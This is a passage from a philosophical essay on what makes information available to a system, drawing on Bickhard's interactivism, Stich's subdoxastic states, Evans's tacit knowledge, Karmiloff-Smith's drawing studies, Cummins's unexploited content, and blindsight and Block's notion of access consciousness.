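Bickhard mainly argues against *encodingism*, his name for the idea that a state represents whatever it corresponds to. In Morse code, three dots stand for the letter S, which is useful because a telegraph wire can carry dots but not letters. But the dots stand for S only for people who already know the letter, the dots and the rule that connects them. Bickhard thinks the same is true of natural correspondences. The neutrino count from a detector in a mine carries information about nuclear fusion in the sun, but only physicists who already know about neutrinos and fusion can treat the count as a sign of fusion. Likewise, an animal can't tell from the activity in its optic nerve alone what that activity corresponds to.

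Bickhard, in *Representational Content in Humans and Machines*, turns this into an argument that encodings can't be the basic kind of representation:

1. An encoding borrows its content from another representation, which it stands in for.
2. That representation may also be an encoding, but the borrowing has to end somewhere.
3. The representation where it ends can't borrow its content from any other.
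4. If it is an encoding all the same, we can say only that it stands for whatever it stands for, which gives it no content.
5. So some representations are not encodings.

This argument is convincing for codes that people invent. For natural correspondences, step 1 depends on what we mean by content. In the same paper, Bickhard says that content constitutes the system's *knowledge* of what a representation is supposed to represent. Millikan and Shea would deny that a frog needs any such knowledge, so the argument refutes them only if we already accept that content must be something the system can grasp.

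Bickhard also objects to Fodor's solution to the disjunction problem. Suppose that a horse on a dark night triggers someone's *cow* state. Fodor's answer was that horses trigger this state only because cows do, whereas cows would trigger it even if horses never did, so the state means *cow*. Bickhard's counterexample is a poison that mimics a neurotransmitter, one of the chemicals that carry signals between neurons. The poison can bind to a neuron's receptor only because the neurotransmitter can, and the reverse is not true. The dependence is one-way here too, but the neuron has only malfunctioned, and nobody would say that it has a false belief.

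### The sceptic's argument

According to an old argument for scepticism, nobody can detect errors in their own representations. Suppose the walker wants to check whether the footbridge comes after the church. The walker can go and look, but looking only produces another representation, which would need checking too. To compare any representation with the world itself, the walker would have to step outside their own mind.

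Bickhard accepts that this argument is valid if all representations are encodings. But animals do learn from their errors, so he concludes that any theory that leads to the sceptic's conclusion must be false. He thinks this rules out theories on which past selection or learning fixes a state's content. To detect its error, a frog that has just snapped at a pebble would have to compare what its state is supposed to represent with what is in front of it. Even if the frog had access to its ancestors' history, and so to what the state is supposed to represent, its only access to the pebble would be through the state it is trying to check.

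It isn't clear that learning requires this comparison. A trained bee that extends its proboscis to hexanol several times and gets no sugar may stop responding, even if it has no access to what its brain states mean. Someone who thinks history determines content can accept that frogs and bees learn this way. Bickhard could reply that such a bee registers only the missing sugar, not that its earlier state was false. But then he has to explain how, on his own account, registering a bad outcome amounts to detecting a false representation.

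### Acting and seeing what happens

His alternative, which he calls *interactivism*, starts from the fact that an animal often has to choose between actions. A frog might be able to reach two flies and a worm, while the shadow of a hawk gives it a reason to jump into the water. Bickhard describes the mechanism roughly as follows:

1. Signals from the eye put the frog into one internal state when there is a fly within reach and into another when there isn't. This state corresponds to the presence of a fly but does not yet represent anything.
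2. The state activates a pointer to an action the frog could perform, such as flicking its tongue to the left, and another pointer to the internal state in which that action should end, such as the state that follows swallowing.
3. The frog selects one of the available actions and performs it.
4. It then either enters the indicated state or fails to.
5. Either result can affect what happens next, for example by starting another attempt or a process of learning.

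On this account, the indication in step 2 is the representation. Its content is that the surroundings meet the conditions for the action to end as indicated. Nothing in the frog lists these conditions, so Bickhard calls them implicit. He also says that the frog represents opportunities to flick its tongue and eat, not flies, which differs from all four earlier accounts of what R means.

He claims this needs no interpreter. A pointer can work like a subroutine's address in a computer program, which makes the computer run the subroutine without anything having to understand the address. The expected outcome is a state of the frog itself, so the frog doesn't have to look at the world from outside to find out whether it has occurred. The account also fits the person in prism glasses, whose reach fails in a way they can detect.

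To explain how we represent objects, Bickhard draws on the psychologist Jean Piaget. A child can look at a toy block, turn it over, drop it or chew it. Each action leads to the others. Turning the block over, for example, lets the child look at the back. These actions also remain possible through many changes. If the child puts the block in a toy box and leaves the room, they require only a few extra steps, such as coming back and opening the box. Burning the block would make them all impossible. Bickhard proposes that representing an object, at its simplest, is having a stable network of indications that such actions are possible. This explanation is only a sketch, but it shows why the account is not limited to an animal's next movement.

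### White grains that don't taste salty

Eloy Parra-Barrero and Yulia Sandamirskaya develop a related idea in *What does it mean to represent?*, where they make detectable error part of what representation is. They propose that representations are falsifiable memory patterns. Someone who takes a rope for a snake assumes it has properties that aren't visible yet, such as being able to bite. These assumptions can turn out false, so the person can discover the mistake.

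In their main example, a system has to work out whether something is salt. It stores sets of features that normally occur together, such as {looking, white} and {tasting, salty}. If at least half of a set's features are present, the rest should be too. The system may conclude that salt is present if at least one set is complete, none is only partly complete and nothing unexpected has happened:

| What is present | {looking, white} | {tasting, salty} | Salt? |
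|---|---|---|---|
| Looking, white | Complete | Absent | Yes |
| Looking, white, tasting, salty | Complete | Complete | Yes |
| Looking, white, tasting | Complete | *Salty* is missing | No |
| Looking, white, catching fire | Complete | Absent, but fire is unexpected | No |

Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya simulated a small neural network that does this for salt and sugar. It has one unit for each substance. The two units inhibit each other, and each can keep itself active once activated. The network also has two error units for each feature. One becomes active when the feature is present but shouldn't be, and the other when it should be present but isn't. Active error units inhibit the salt and sugar units. In the simulated situations, the error units stay silent while the features fit the current interpretation and become active when they don't. The simulation illustrates the proposal and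 isn't a model of any particular part of the brain.

*What does it mean to represent?* contrasts this with a feed-forward network, in which signals pass only from input to output. If such a network learns to judge age from wrinkles, it will classify a young face with painted wrinkles as old. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya say that the network has made no mistake from its own point of view, because the wrinkles it responded to were there. They also deny that the intestines represent food, because the intestines just push along whatever they contain. This example is less clear than they suggest, because the gut can also trigger vomiting.

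The network shows that a simple mechanism can detect a conflict without an inner reader. But the error units detect only conflicts among the network's own states, so if the input that signals saltiness failed, the network would reject real salt. The "salty" unit also has that name only because the researchers chose it, so Bickhard could object that the unit's content is borrowed, like that of the dots in Morse code.

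### Whether an expected outcome is already a representation

The definition would be circular if the frog had to represent the outcome of its snap before it could register a failure. Bickhard accepts that the definition would be circular if the outcome were something in the outside world. He therefore makes the outcome an internal state, which the system can point to without representing it.

This reply works. Suppose that some cells in a frog become fully active after the frog swallows, and that the sight of a fly partly activates them. If they don't become fully active within a second, another cell fires. A physiologist could describe this circuit in terms of connections and delays, without saying that any part of it expects anything. It is harder to explain why the cell's firing signals an *error* and not just another event. In a footnote to *Interactivism*, Bickhard admits that "indication"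 and "anticipation" already imply a standard that the system may fail to meet. He derives this standard from his account of function. The circuit helps to keep the frog alive, and a failed snap doesn't. That account mentions only physical contributions to the frog's survival, so the definition isn't circular.

But the circuit detects less than Bickhard needs. When a snap fails, the frog can register only that it hasn't entered the indicated state. Perhaps there was no fly, the fly moved, or the frog's tongue was injured. Bickhard says a failure shows that at least one of the presuppositions was false, but not which one. The frog can also register a success when it has made an error: if a lead pellet slides down its throat as easily as a fly, it still enters the indicated state.

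Whether the frog was wrong depends on what it represented. If it represented that a snap would lead to swallowing, it can check this, but it was right about the pellet. If it represented that a snap would provide food, it was wrong, and it didn't detect this when it swallowed. Bickhard has answered the sceptic about the first kind of content, which concerns the frog's own future states. For the second kind, his frog is in much the same position as the bee that gets no sugar. Both can register a bad outcome if one occurs and learn from it, but neither can compare its representation with the world.

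### Thermostats and kidneys

A thermostat turns on the heating when the room is colder than its setting. The mismatch shows that the room is cold, which isn't an error by the thermostat. Suppose we add a timer that sounds an alarm if the heating has been on for an hour and the room is still too cold. This device performs an action that should lead to a particular internal state, and it registers when that state doesn't occur. It seems to do everything that the frog's circuit does.

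Bickhard probably wouldn't see the simplicity of this case as a problem. He argues that any good theory of representation should have trivial examples, because evolution couldn't have started with complicated ones. He thinks even single-celled organisms could have the necessary control structures. He also mentions hierarchies of *servomechanisms* (devices that use feedback to reach or hold a target), in which success and failure can have further effects. In that paper, he hopes his theory will help people build machines with genuine representations.

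However, his account of function lets him exclude the thermostat. A flame or a bacterium stops existing if cut off from its surroundings for long, whereas a thermostat can last for years in a drawer. A cold room is bad for the people in it but doesn't threaten the thermostat, so on this account nothing has gone wrong *for the thermostat*.

This reply excludes the thermostat but not the system that controls how concentrated a person's blood is, which also uses feedback and is necessary for survival. The definition therefore faces the same problem with kidneys as the one based on selected functions. It is also unclear why survival should matter. A thermostat and a living control system could have the same pattern of connections, so that each responded to its failures in the same way. Survival would explain why the failures were bad for only one of them, but not why the information was available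 to only that one.

### Animals that never correct themselves

Bickhard's definition doesn't automatically exclude a frog that snapped at a dummy fly all day and never learned to ignore it, because he requires only that the error be *detectable*. He concedes that a failure may have very little effect in the simplest systems. But the failure still puts the system into a different state, and a more complex system could use that difference to learn.

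This makes the requirement very weak, because nearly every failed action leaves a system in a different state from a successful one. If a silk tree folds its leaves in full daylight, it makes less sugar that day, and a more complex tree could use that difference to correct its timing. To exclude the tree, we could require that some mechanism already in the system respond to the failure. This would also exclude the frog unless something in it responds to a failed snap, even if only by trying again. That seems a reasonable place to draw the line, although Bickhard doesn't draw it there.

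The definition deals better with information that nobody happens to use. Bickhard points out that a frog is still set up to respond to a fly when there is no fly around. Similarly, the walker's memory of the route still prepares them, on a day at home, to turn left after the church and to notice if the footbridge is gone. But this works because the memory is about something the walker can do. If the walker wrongly remembers that it rained on a particular childhood walk, and no record of the weather survives, it is hard to think of any action that would reveal the mistake.

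## Tacit grammar and children's drawings: information in a mind but not available to the rest of it

The walker who wrongly remembers rain on a childhood walk may never do anything that reveals the mistake, but can still do a lot with the memory. Together with the belief that their grandmother took an umbrella whenever it rained, it leads to the conclusion that she had one that day. The walker can also mention the rain in a letter, or use it to explain why nobody took photographs. This suggests another definition:

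> Information is available to a system if it can combine with the system's other information and serve many purposes.

The philosopher Gareth Evans described this feature of beliefs in 1981. A rat that has been sick after eating something may avoid that food. A person who believes the food is poisonous can also avoid it, but might instead lock it away from children, give it to an enemy or take small doses to build up immunity, depending on their other beliefs and on what they want. Evans thought the rat's state could be used only to avoid the food.

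### Rules that speakers follow but can't state

The word "her" can't refer to Ann in "Ann admires her", but it can in "Ann thinks that Mary admires her". Very roughly, "her" can't refer to the subject of its own clause. English speakers routinely follow this rule, but few could state it.

Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, considers people with no training in grammar who learn from a few examples to sort sentences into grammatical and ungrammatical. They sort new sentences consistently but can't say how they do it. Stich supposes they have internal states that store information about the grammar of their language. He calls such states *subdoxastic*, meaning they help produce beliefs without being beliefs.

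He gives two other examples. The psychologist Béla Julesz showed people two copies of a random pattern of black and white dots, one to each eye. When he shifted part of one copy sideways, people saw that part in front of the rest or behind it. Their visual systems must have registered the shift, but the viewers knew only that some dots looked nearer. In the other example, E. H. Hess showed men two photographs of a young woman, identical except that he had enlarged her pupils in one. The men found her more attractive in that one but couldn't say why.

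According to Stich, these states differ from beliefs in two ways. People have no conscious access to them, whereas normal adults can usually say what they believe if asked. The states are also largely isolated from general inference, while almost any belief can lead to almost any other, given suitable further beliefs. Suppose you believe that if a certain grammatical rule holds, the linguist Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. You will probably conclude that he is mistaken if you also believe that the rule holds, but not if your language system merely stores the rule. The stored rule can still help you to understand a sentence or to judge it grammatical, but it contributes to very few conclusions.

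The pupil example shows why Stich needs the second mark. Some of Hess's men might have noticed the difference if he had told them to look for it, much as people recall their mother's maiden name only when someone asks. Stich thinks asking about the name brings up a belief the person already had, while asking about the pupils leads the person to form a new one. Until the person forms that belief, the information about the pupils can't combine with a belief about, say, enlarged earlobes to produce the conclusion that several features were larger.

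Stich suspects that the two marks occur together for a reason, but doesn't claim to know what it is. *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, a post on the Brains blog that shares its title with Stich's paper, describes a case in which only one of them is present. You are disposed to judge that a grammatical principle is true, and you believe that if it is true then Chomsky is mistaken, but you have no disposition to draw the conclusion. Your state is isolated, yet it seems much more like a belief than the ordinary speaker's grammar does, which is a problem for isolation as a test of belief. The principle seems to be available to you for conversation but not for reasoning, so anyone who calls information "available" needs to specify what it is available for.

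### A language with a hundred sentences

In proposing his marks, Stich assumes that speakers have stored grammatical information. But two different grammars may allow exactly the same sentences, and the philosopher W. V. Quine doubted that anything about a speaker could determine which one guides the speaker. Evans answered this doubt using a very small language.

The language has ten names, *a* to *j*, and ten predicates, *F* to *O*. Each sentence joins one predicate to one name, so there are 100 sentences. *Fa* means that John is bald, *Ga* that John is happy and *Fb* that Harry is bald. We can state the meanings in two ways. The first theory is a list with one axiom for each sentence:

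- *Fa* is true if and only if John is bald.
- *Ga* is true if and only if John is happy.
- And so on, for 100 axioms in all.

The second theory has 21 axioms, namely ten for the names, ten for the predicates and one for combining them:

- *a* refers to John (and nine more like this).
- *F* applies to bald things (and nine more like this).
- A sentence that joins a predicate to a name is true if and only if the predicate applies to what the name refers to.

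Both theories give the same meanings for all 100 sentences, so we can't choose between them by asking speakers what the sentences mean. Evans proposed that the difference lies in what causes the speaker's understanding. A speaker who fits the second theory has a single underlying state for the name *a*, which plays a part in understanding all ten sentences that contain that name. A speaker who fits the list has a separate state for each sentence.

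Learning and loss can provide evidence about which kind of speaker someone is:

| What happens | A state for each sentence | A state for each word |
|---|---|---|
| The learner hears only *Fa*, *Gb*, *Hc* and so on to *Oj*, with their meanings | Understands those 10 sentences | Can understand all 100, given the rule for combining |
| The speaker learns a new name, *k*, from *Fk* | Understands 1 new sentence | Understands 10 new sentences |
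| An injury destroys one state | Loses 1 sentence | Loses the 10 sentences that contain the word |

Neither sort of evidence is conclusive. A learner might work out what the words mean, use those meanings to store 100 separate entries in memory, and then forget the meanings. This learner would go beyond the examples but end up with a list. An injury might destroy ten separate entries at once if they lay close together in the brain. But if speakers repeatedly lost all the sentences with a certain word and no others, the list theory could explain this only as a coincidence.

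Martin Davies made Evans's requirement more exact in 1987. He required causes in the speaker to match derivations in the theory, so where the theory uses one axiom to derive several results, one state in the speaker must help to cause all the corresponding judgements. This matters for the 21st axiom, because Evans had described a state for each of the twenty words but none for the rule that combines them. A third theory needs only 20 axioms because it builds that rule into the predicates. Its axiom for *F*, for instance, is that joining *F* to a name makes a true sentence if and only if the thing named is bald. By Davies's standard, a speaker embodies the 21-axiom theory only if some further state helps the speaker understand every sentence. Damage to that state could leave the speaker knowing what each word stands for but unable to understand any sentence.

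Evans and Davies show that tacit knowledge can have a definite structure that we could discover by experiment. They also show that isolation is relative, since the state for *a* combines with ten other states inside the language system but may combine with nothing outside it. By the definition under test, the information that *a* refers to John is therefore available to the language system to a limited degree, but not to the speaker in the way a belief is.

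### A house that doesn't exist

Isolated information sometimes becomes more widely available, as the developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith tried to show with children's drawings. For *Constraints on representational change* (1990), she asked 54 children aged 4 to 11 to draw a house and then a house that doesn't exist, and to do the same for a man and an animal. According to *Relationships between procedural rigidity and interrepresentational change in children's drawing behavior*, she chose familiar subjects that the children had mastered. Children showed mastery by keeping both the finished picture and the order of the strokes the same from one drawing to the next.

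The 4- to 6-year-olds mostly altered the size or shape of a part or left a part out, often one they would normally have drawn near the end. The 8- to 10-year-olds did these things too, but they also moved parts, turned them round, and added parts from other kinds of thing, such as an animal's body on a man. When Karmiloff-Smith asked some 5-year-olds to draw a man with two heads, they tended to draw the second head and then give it its own body, as if they couldn't stop the usual sequence in the middle.

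She concluded that a young child draws a man using a procedure that runs from beginning to end. The procedure contains information about heads and arms, but other processes can't access the parts separately. Later, the child's mind *redescribes* the procedure, storing some of the same information again in a form that other processes can use. In her full account, the parts become available first for new combinations, then to consciousness, and finally for description in words. She thought that redescription happens after the child has mastered the skill and doesn't need failure to trigger it, whereas in Bickhard's picture animals learn by detecting errors.

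In 1993, Karmiloff-Smith and the philosopher Andy Clark used this idea to distinguish knowledge that is merely *in* a system from knowledge that is also *for* the system. NETtalk, an artificial neural network that learned to pronounce written English, illustrates the difference. Researchers found that its internal states for vowels formed one group and those for consonants another. But the network could use this distinction only to pronounce words, not, for example, to count the vowels in them.

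Later research supports part of the account of drawing. Picard and Vinter (2005), in *Activités de dessin et flexibilité représentationnelle*, confirmed that children make more such changes as they get older. But they found that the wording of the instructions matters, and that the order of strokes constrains children less than Karmiloff-Smith thought. Spensley and Taylor (1999), in *The Development of Cognitive Flexibility*, tested her claim with drawings of a man with a beard. They pointed out that a compiled procedure, in the computing sense, is a fixed sequence of commands recoded for speed. *Development of graphic formulas for the depiction of familiar objects* cites many experiments against the idea that children draw this way, and notes that Karmiloff-Smith revised it.

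Even children of 3 or 4 can change parts of a familiar drawing if an adult asks for a specific change. So perhaps the parts were available to the younger children, who had trouble thinking of a house that doesn't exist. The distinction between knowledge in a system and knowledge for it still holds, but a child's failure to use information on one task is weak evidence that the information is unavailable.

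### The chess program and its queen

A drawing procedure may fix the order of head, body and legs without containing any record of that order. Daniel Dennett described a similar case in computing, in which the designer of one chess program said that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful because an opponent could count on chasing the queen around the board, but the rival program contained nothing that meant "I should get my queen out early".

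*Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) distinguishes several ways for this to happen. In one, the information lies in the order of the program's steps. A program that diagnoses faults in circuits might check the capacitors only after it has verified the power supply. When it reaches the capacitors, it has the information that the power supply works, although it hasn't stored a statement of that fact. Similarly, a chess program might consider moves with its weakest pieces first and go on to stronger pieces only if it finds no good move. If it rates aggressive moves highly, few early moves with weak pieces will be good enough, so it will reach the queen too soon.

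In other cases, part of the information lies in the surroundings. Directions such as "two lefts, a right, opposite the blue Chevy station wagon" may lead you to a friend's house, but you can't work out the address from them without checking a map or walking the route. Similarly, a chess program might open poorly in a way that good opponents always exploit, so that it can save its knights only by bringing its queen out early. The early queen moves then result from both the program's tactics and its opponents' replies.

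Cummins also considers a program that does contain the instruction to bring out the queen early. He denies that even this program believes it should. The program executes the rule but doesn't represent it, any more than a rubber band represents the rule "if pulled, then stretch". It does represent the positions of the pieces, because it stores them and can use them as premises in reasoning. If it learns from experience, it can also revise them in light of evidence. It can't use its own instructions as premises or revise them in this way.

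A file containing the instructions may exist on the computer's disk, but Cummins replies that this file represents the rule to the *interpreter*, the separate program that reads and runs the chess program, and not to the chess program itself. Information can therefore be available to one system and not to another on the same machine. The example also raises a doubt about tacit grammar. If speakers merely execute grammatical rules, there may be no state that represents those rules, and so nothing for the rest of the mind to access. Stich himself doubts that speakers store the rules of grammar one by one.

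### Information that the system can read off quickly

In 1990, David Kirsh proposed that we judge how explicit information is by how much work the system has to do to extract it, rather than by whether a separate symbol stands for it, as these cases might suggest. On his account, information is fully explicit when the system can extract it almost immediately, in a time that doesn't grow with the size of the problem.

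Decimal notation makes explicit, in this sense, whether a number is even, because the last digit is enough to tell. Base three, where each place is worth three times the one to its right, contains the same information about every number, but the last digit isn't enough. For example, 5 is written "12" and 14 is written "112". Both end in 2, but only 14 is even. One has to add up all the digits and check whether the total is even, which takes longer for longer numbers.

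Kirsh's proposal improves on linear decodability because it depends on the system's own abilities and on how much effort the system needs. For example, a person who has memorised a long list of even numbers in base three could recognise them at a glance. But a strict time limit may exclude too much, since longer sentences take longer to understand but still seem to state things explicitly. *Explicitness with psychological ground* (1998) therefore treats explicitness as a matter of degree, though it still requires a suitable structure. It draws on Karmiloff-Smith's work for support.

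How quickly a system can extract information also doesn't determine how many things it can do with it. People understand most sentences within a second, so their language systems must quickly extract whatever grammatical information they use. By Kirsh's standard, that information may be quite explicit for those systems, yet the speaker still can't use it in an argument about Chomsky. Someone may need an hour to work out a consequence of two beliefs, but can then use it for anything.

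### Content that a system can't yet exploit

Learning can make information available without changing the state that contains it. Suppose the walker remembers that the way home goes three blocks north and then four blocks east. This determines that home is five blocks away in a straight line, about 53 degrees east of north. But the walker follows the turnings one by one and has never learned to work out a short cut. Years later the walker learns how, and uses the same memory to go straight home across the park.

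*Representation and unexploited content* (Cummins, Blackmon and colleagues, 2006) calls content of this kind *unexploited*, meaning that the representation has it but the system can't currently use it. The paper argues that cognitive science needs such content and that teleosemantics can't allow for it. Before the walker learned to take short cuts, nothing in it had the function of using the memory to find the straight line home. On a teleosemantic theory, then, the memory had no content about the straight line, and the walker's learning would have had to create it. It seems more natural to say that the walker learned to use content that was already there.

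If they are right, the criterion of internal availability is false as it stands, because a state can represent something before the information is available to the system. *The scientific use of 'representation' and 'function'* (2008) summarises another of Cummins's arguments against definitions by use, which is that they make scientific explanations empty. We want to say that the walker gets home *because* the memory is accurate, but this would explain nothing if accuracy just consisted in the walker's getting home.

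The charge of emptiness is strong against theories that define content by present success, but weaker against Millikan's and Shea's. On their theories, earlier successes help determine what a state represents, and its accuracy can then help explain a new success.

The case for unexploited content is harder to answer. A teleosemanticist could say that the early memory carried only *information* about the straight line, and that this was all the walker needed in order to learn. The two views differ over errors. Suppose the memory is mistaken and the route really goes four blocks north. Cummins and colleagues would have to say that the memory was already wrong about the straight line before the walker could work it out, while the teleosemanticist can say that it was wrong only about the turnings. Both views predict that the first short cut will go wrong, so it is hard to see what would decide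 between them.

Cummins and colleagues suspect that philosophers have overlooked unexploited content partly because they confuse representing with indicating. The firing of a frog's convexity detector indicates something small and dark, such as a fly, but no parts of the firing correspond to parts of the fly. The parts of a map do correspond to parts of the terrain, and the relations between them contain far more information than any one traveller uses. Cummins's theory of representation relies on this kind of shared structure. But in a dry region, a tree's series of wide and narrow rings can also match a series of wet and dry years. If shared structure were enough for representation, the tree would represent centuries of rainfall without ever being able to exploit that content. Anyone who wants to exclude the tree has to require that the system could come to exploit the content, which brings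 back the problem of deciding which changes to the system to allow.

### Combining states and combining contents

The definition by integration appears circular because inference depends on content. "It rained" and "if it rained, she had an umbrella" together imply "she had an umbrella" because of what they mean. If combining information means drawing inferences from it, the information must already be the content of some state before it can be combined with anything.

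Stich discusses a related argument by the philosopher Gilbert Harman, who held that perception involves inference starting from the stimulation of the retina. Harman also held that inference relates only beliefs, so he counted the stimulations as beliefs. Stich accepts that perception may involve inference but rejects the principle that only beliefs can take part in it. He thinks it is an empirical question whether a process in the visual system is enough like ordinary reasoning to count as inference.

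This makes room for inference among subdoxastic states, but they still need contents. In Stich's brief account, a state represents something if it resembles the belief in that thing, for example in its causes or the inferences it takes part in. He adds that how much resemblance we require depends on the project. This account is harmless for Stich's purpose of separating beliefs from other states, but it would make a definition of availability circular, because it explains a state's content partly by its inferences. It would also let an investigator's interests help decide what the state represents.

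We could instead describe combination in purely causal terms, so that two states combine when they jointly produce a third. Computers draw inferences in this way, because their circuits respond to the physical form of symbols and not to their meaning. But the tree's states also combine in this sense, since the way it sways depends on both the thickness of its trunk, which carries information about its age, and the weight of its wet leaves, which carries information about rain. Davies's condition alone doesn't exclude the tree either, because the thickness of the trunk is a common cause of many different movements, just as the state for *a* is a common cause of many different judgements. The state for *a* counts as tacit knowledge because its results are judgements, which already have contents.

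The best repair uses part of the definition by functions. It requires a mechanism that exists because responding to the two states together benefited earlier systems when the world was as both states indicated. Honeybees that smell a familiar flower and fly to where they remember finding it probably have such a mechanism, but the tree's swaying doesn't involve one. This version avoids circularity because it relies on functions. Integration adds only the requirement that the information be combined with several other pieces of information and used in several ways.

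### How much integration is enough?

The added requirement has to be fairly demanding to exclude simple regulation in the body. The release of vasopressin, the hormone that makes the kidneys retain water, depends on both blood pressure and how concentrated the blood is, so this system combines two kinds of information. A single signal in the body can also have many uses. Adrenaline speeds up the heart, widens the airways and makes the liver release sugar, but nobody thinks that having these effects makes it a thought.

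But full integration is impossible. A person with only 1,000 beliefs would have 499,500 pairs to consider, and more than 166 million groups of three. Nobody considers them all, and people never draw some obvious conclusions. David Lewis admitted that he had once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Each belief guided him on some occasions, but he hadn't brought all three together.

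*Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* makes a similar point about people whose words and actions conflict. Some philosophers count only the state behind the words as a belief, because it seems better integrated or more sensitive to evidence. The paper replies that these philosophers overestimate the sophistication of verbal states and underestimate that of non-verbal ones, and that both meet these standards only imperfectly.

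It seems better, then, to treat integration as a matter of degree. A state that can only trigger a snap has very little, Evans's state for a name has some within one domain, and the walker's memory of the route has a great deal. But we still have to decide how much integration a state needs to represent anything. If we set the threshold at the level of human belief, the frog's eye represents nothing to the frog, and the information about the shifted dots that lets people see depth represents nothing to them. A threshold low enough to include both would also include the hormones.

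We don't need a single threshold for availability if we say which system we mean and what it might use the information for. For example, a linguist may argue against a grammatical rule in sentences that follow it. Whatever information about the rule guides those sentences is available to the linguist's language system for producing them, but not to the linguist for judging the argument.

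## Blindsight: information that guides action but is not available to the person

A linguist judging an argument about grammar can draw on almost anything they know, but not on the tacit rules that shape their own sentences. We could define availability by what this wider system, the whole person, can do:

> Information is available to a system if the system as a whole can use it to reason, make reports and control its actions.

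Philosophers and neuroscientists developed definitions like this mainly to explain consciousness. Their usual test case is *blindsight*, in which people with brain damage respond correctly to things they say they can't see.

### Guessing at things in the blind field

Each half of the primary visual cortex (V1) receives signals from the opposite half of the visual field, so people with damage to one half report that they are blind on the opposite side. But some signals from the eye travel along pathways that bypass V1. Weiskrantz (1996), in *Blindsight revisited*, notes that these pathways contain five times as many fibres as the auditory nerve.

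In one of the first experiments, in 1974, a patient known as DB guessed where a light had flashed in his blind field. According to *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account*, his eye movements matched the light's position only weakly, but he did much better when reaching for it with a finger. He also distinguished an X from an O, and a horizontal line from a vertical one, well above chance.

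Researchers have studied another patient, GY, even more closely. He lost nearly all of V1 on the left side in a traffic accident at the age of eight. Weiskrantz describes an experiment in which a small spot moved across GY's blind field in one of two directions. GY pressed one of two keys to indicate the direction, guessing if necessary, and one of two other keys to indicate whether he had any experience of the spot, however slight. When the researchers reduced the contrast between the spot and its background, he reported an experience on far fewer trials, but his judgements of direction remained accurate. When the spot moved slowly, he reported no experience but still judged its direction well. Michel and Lau (2021), in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, say that such patients are sometimes right more than 90 per cent of the time, although the patients tend to say they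 are just guessing.

Light that scatters into the intact half of the field can't explain these results. Patients reliably detected a light in their damaged field, but not when it fell entirely on the natural blind spot within that field, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. If they had been relying on scattered light, they should have detected it there too. Still, only a minority of people with V1 damage show blindsight.

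The psychologist Daniel Schacter proposed a model that offers one possible explanation of blindsight. Specialised parts of the brain send their results to an executive system, which controls reasoning, speech and action, but they also connect directly to the system that produces responses. In blindsight, the damage would cut the connection to the executive system and spare the direct one. Some evidence for this comes from people with alexia, who can read only letter by letter. They guessed better about a word when it appeared for a quarter of a second than when it appeared for two seconds. Perhaps the longer time allowed the executive system to take over and start spelling out the word. The philosopher Ned Block presents this explanation but says that it is speculative.

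### Access consciousness

Block (1994), in *On a Confusion About a Function of Consciousness*, uses blindsight to separate two concepts of consciousness. *Phenomenal consciousness* is experience, such as what it is like to see red or feel pain. A state has *access consciousness* if, because the person is in it, a representation of its content is poised for use as a premise in reasoning, for the rational control of action, and for the rational control of speech. These three conditions are jointly sufficient, but Block doesn't require the one about speech, because he wants to allow that chimpanzees can have access-conscious states.

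GY's information about the spot doesn't meet these conditions. It affects which key he presses, but he can't use it as a premise, and he doesn't act on it unless someone asks him to guess. Block mentions Anthony Marcel's observation that a thirsty patient wouldn't reach for a glass of water in the blind field. But Block adds that real patients probably can't see shapes there well enough to pick out a glass.

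Block then imagines a *super-blindsighter*, who has learned to prompt himself. Without anyone asking, he finds himself thinking that there is an X in his blind field, much as some people just know what time it is. He says he has no visual experience of the X, but he can mention it, reason about it and act on it. Block concludes that the state of his visual system is access-conscious without being phenomenally conscious, though nobody has clearly found a real super-blindsighter.

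The super-blindsighter differs only slightly from GY, and Block admits that he could have drawn the line in his definition elsewhere. He distinguishes the poor access of real patients from the medium access of the super-blindsighter and the high-quality access of ordinary sight. He requires medium access because this suits his argument about consciousness, and says "there is no right or wrong here". This is a reasonable way to introduce a technical term, but someone who wants to know whether GY's information is really available to him needs a further reason to require medium access.

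Indirect routes are also difficult to exclude. After GY presses the key for "up", he may think, "My guesses are usually right, so it probably moved up." He can then use the information as a premise. Block replies that a belief in one's own guess is a separate state, and that a state shouldn't count as access-conscious if it makes its content usable only by causing another state. However, the super-blindsighter's visual state also seems to make its content usable only by causing a thought. So does ordinary sight, if we reason with beliefs about what we see. Block leaves open how to define the difference between direct and indirect routes, although his distinction between GY and the super-blindsighter depends on it.

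### Available, poised and accessed

The walker's memory of the route is available during dinner at home, while the walker is thinking about something else. The memory is poised for use when the walker steps out of the office to go home. The walker accesses it when using it to turn left after the church.

Stoljar's *In Praise of Poise* explains why Block needs the middle case. Someone who sees a Tintin book on the floor is disposed to reach for it if they want it, and to say that it is there if asked. Nearly every belief, intention or perception comes with dispositions like these, so a definition based on them would make nearly every mental state access-conscious. Being poised is a stronger condition because it means being on the verge of doing these things.

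Tyler Burge objected that even being poised isn't enough for consciousness. He describes imagining a rainy night in Salisbury while his mind works unconsciously on some philosophy. His reasoning may be able to draw on these thoughts freely, and he could become aware of them whenever he liked, but for now they are unconscious. Block later changed his definition to require, in Stoljar's reconstruction, that a representation be globally *broadcast* for free use in controlling thought and action.

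Stoljar doubts that this helps. If "for free use" means that the person could use the representation, Burge's unconscious thoughts might still qualify. If it means that some system is actually using the representation, they might also qualify, because people sometimes work on a problem unconsciously for weeks before the answer comes. Stoljar still requires the state to be poised, but adds that it must be poised *because* the person is attending to its content. Attending to the Tintin book makes the person more likely to do what seeing it already disposed them to do, and enough attention makes them poised to do it. On this account, Burge's thoughts become access-conscious only when he attends to them.

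These are good reasons to think that consciousness requires more than a disposition, but representation doesn't require as much. The walker's memory still represents the route while the walker is thinking about dinner. If representation required information to be poised or broadcast, most of what people know would stop representing anything whenever their attention was elsewhere. A definition of internal availability should therefore include information that the walker can retrieve, which is roughly the disposition that Block and Stoljar reject as too weak for their purpose.

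### What the information has to reach

Other philosophers and scientists have proposed related conditions, but they disagree about what the information must be available to.

David Chalmers, in *The Conscious Mind* (1996), uses the phrase *direct availability for global control* for information that is ready to guide a wide range of behaviour, including speech. The word "direct" excludes memories that a person would first have to retrieve. GY's information about the spot guides only one kind of response, and only on request, so it isn't available for global control.

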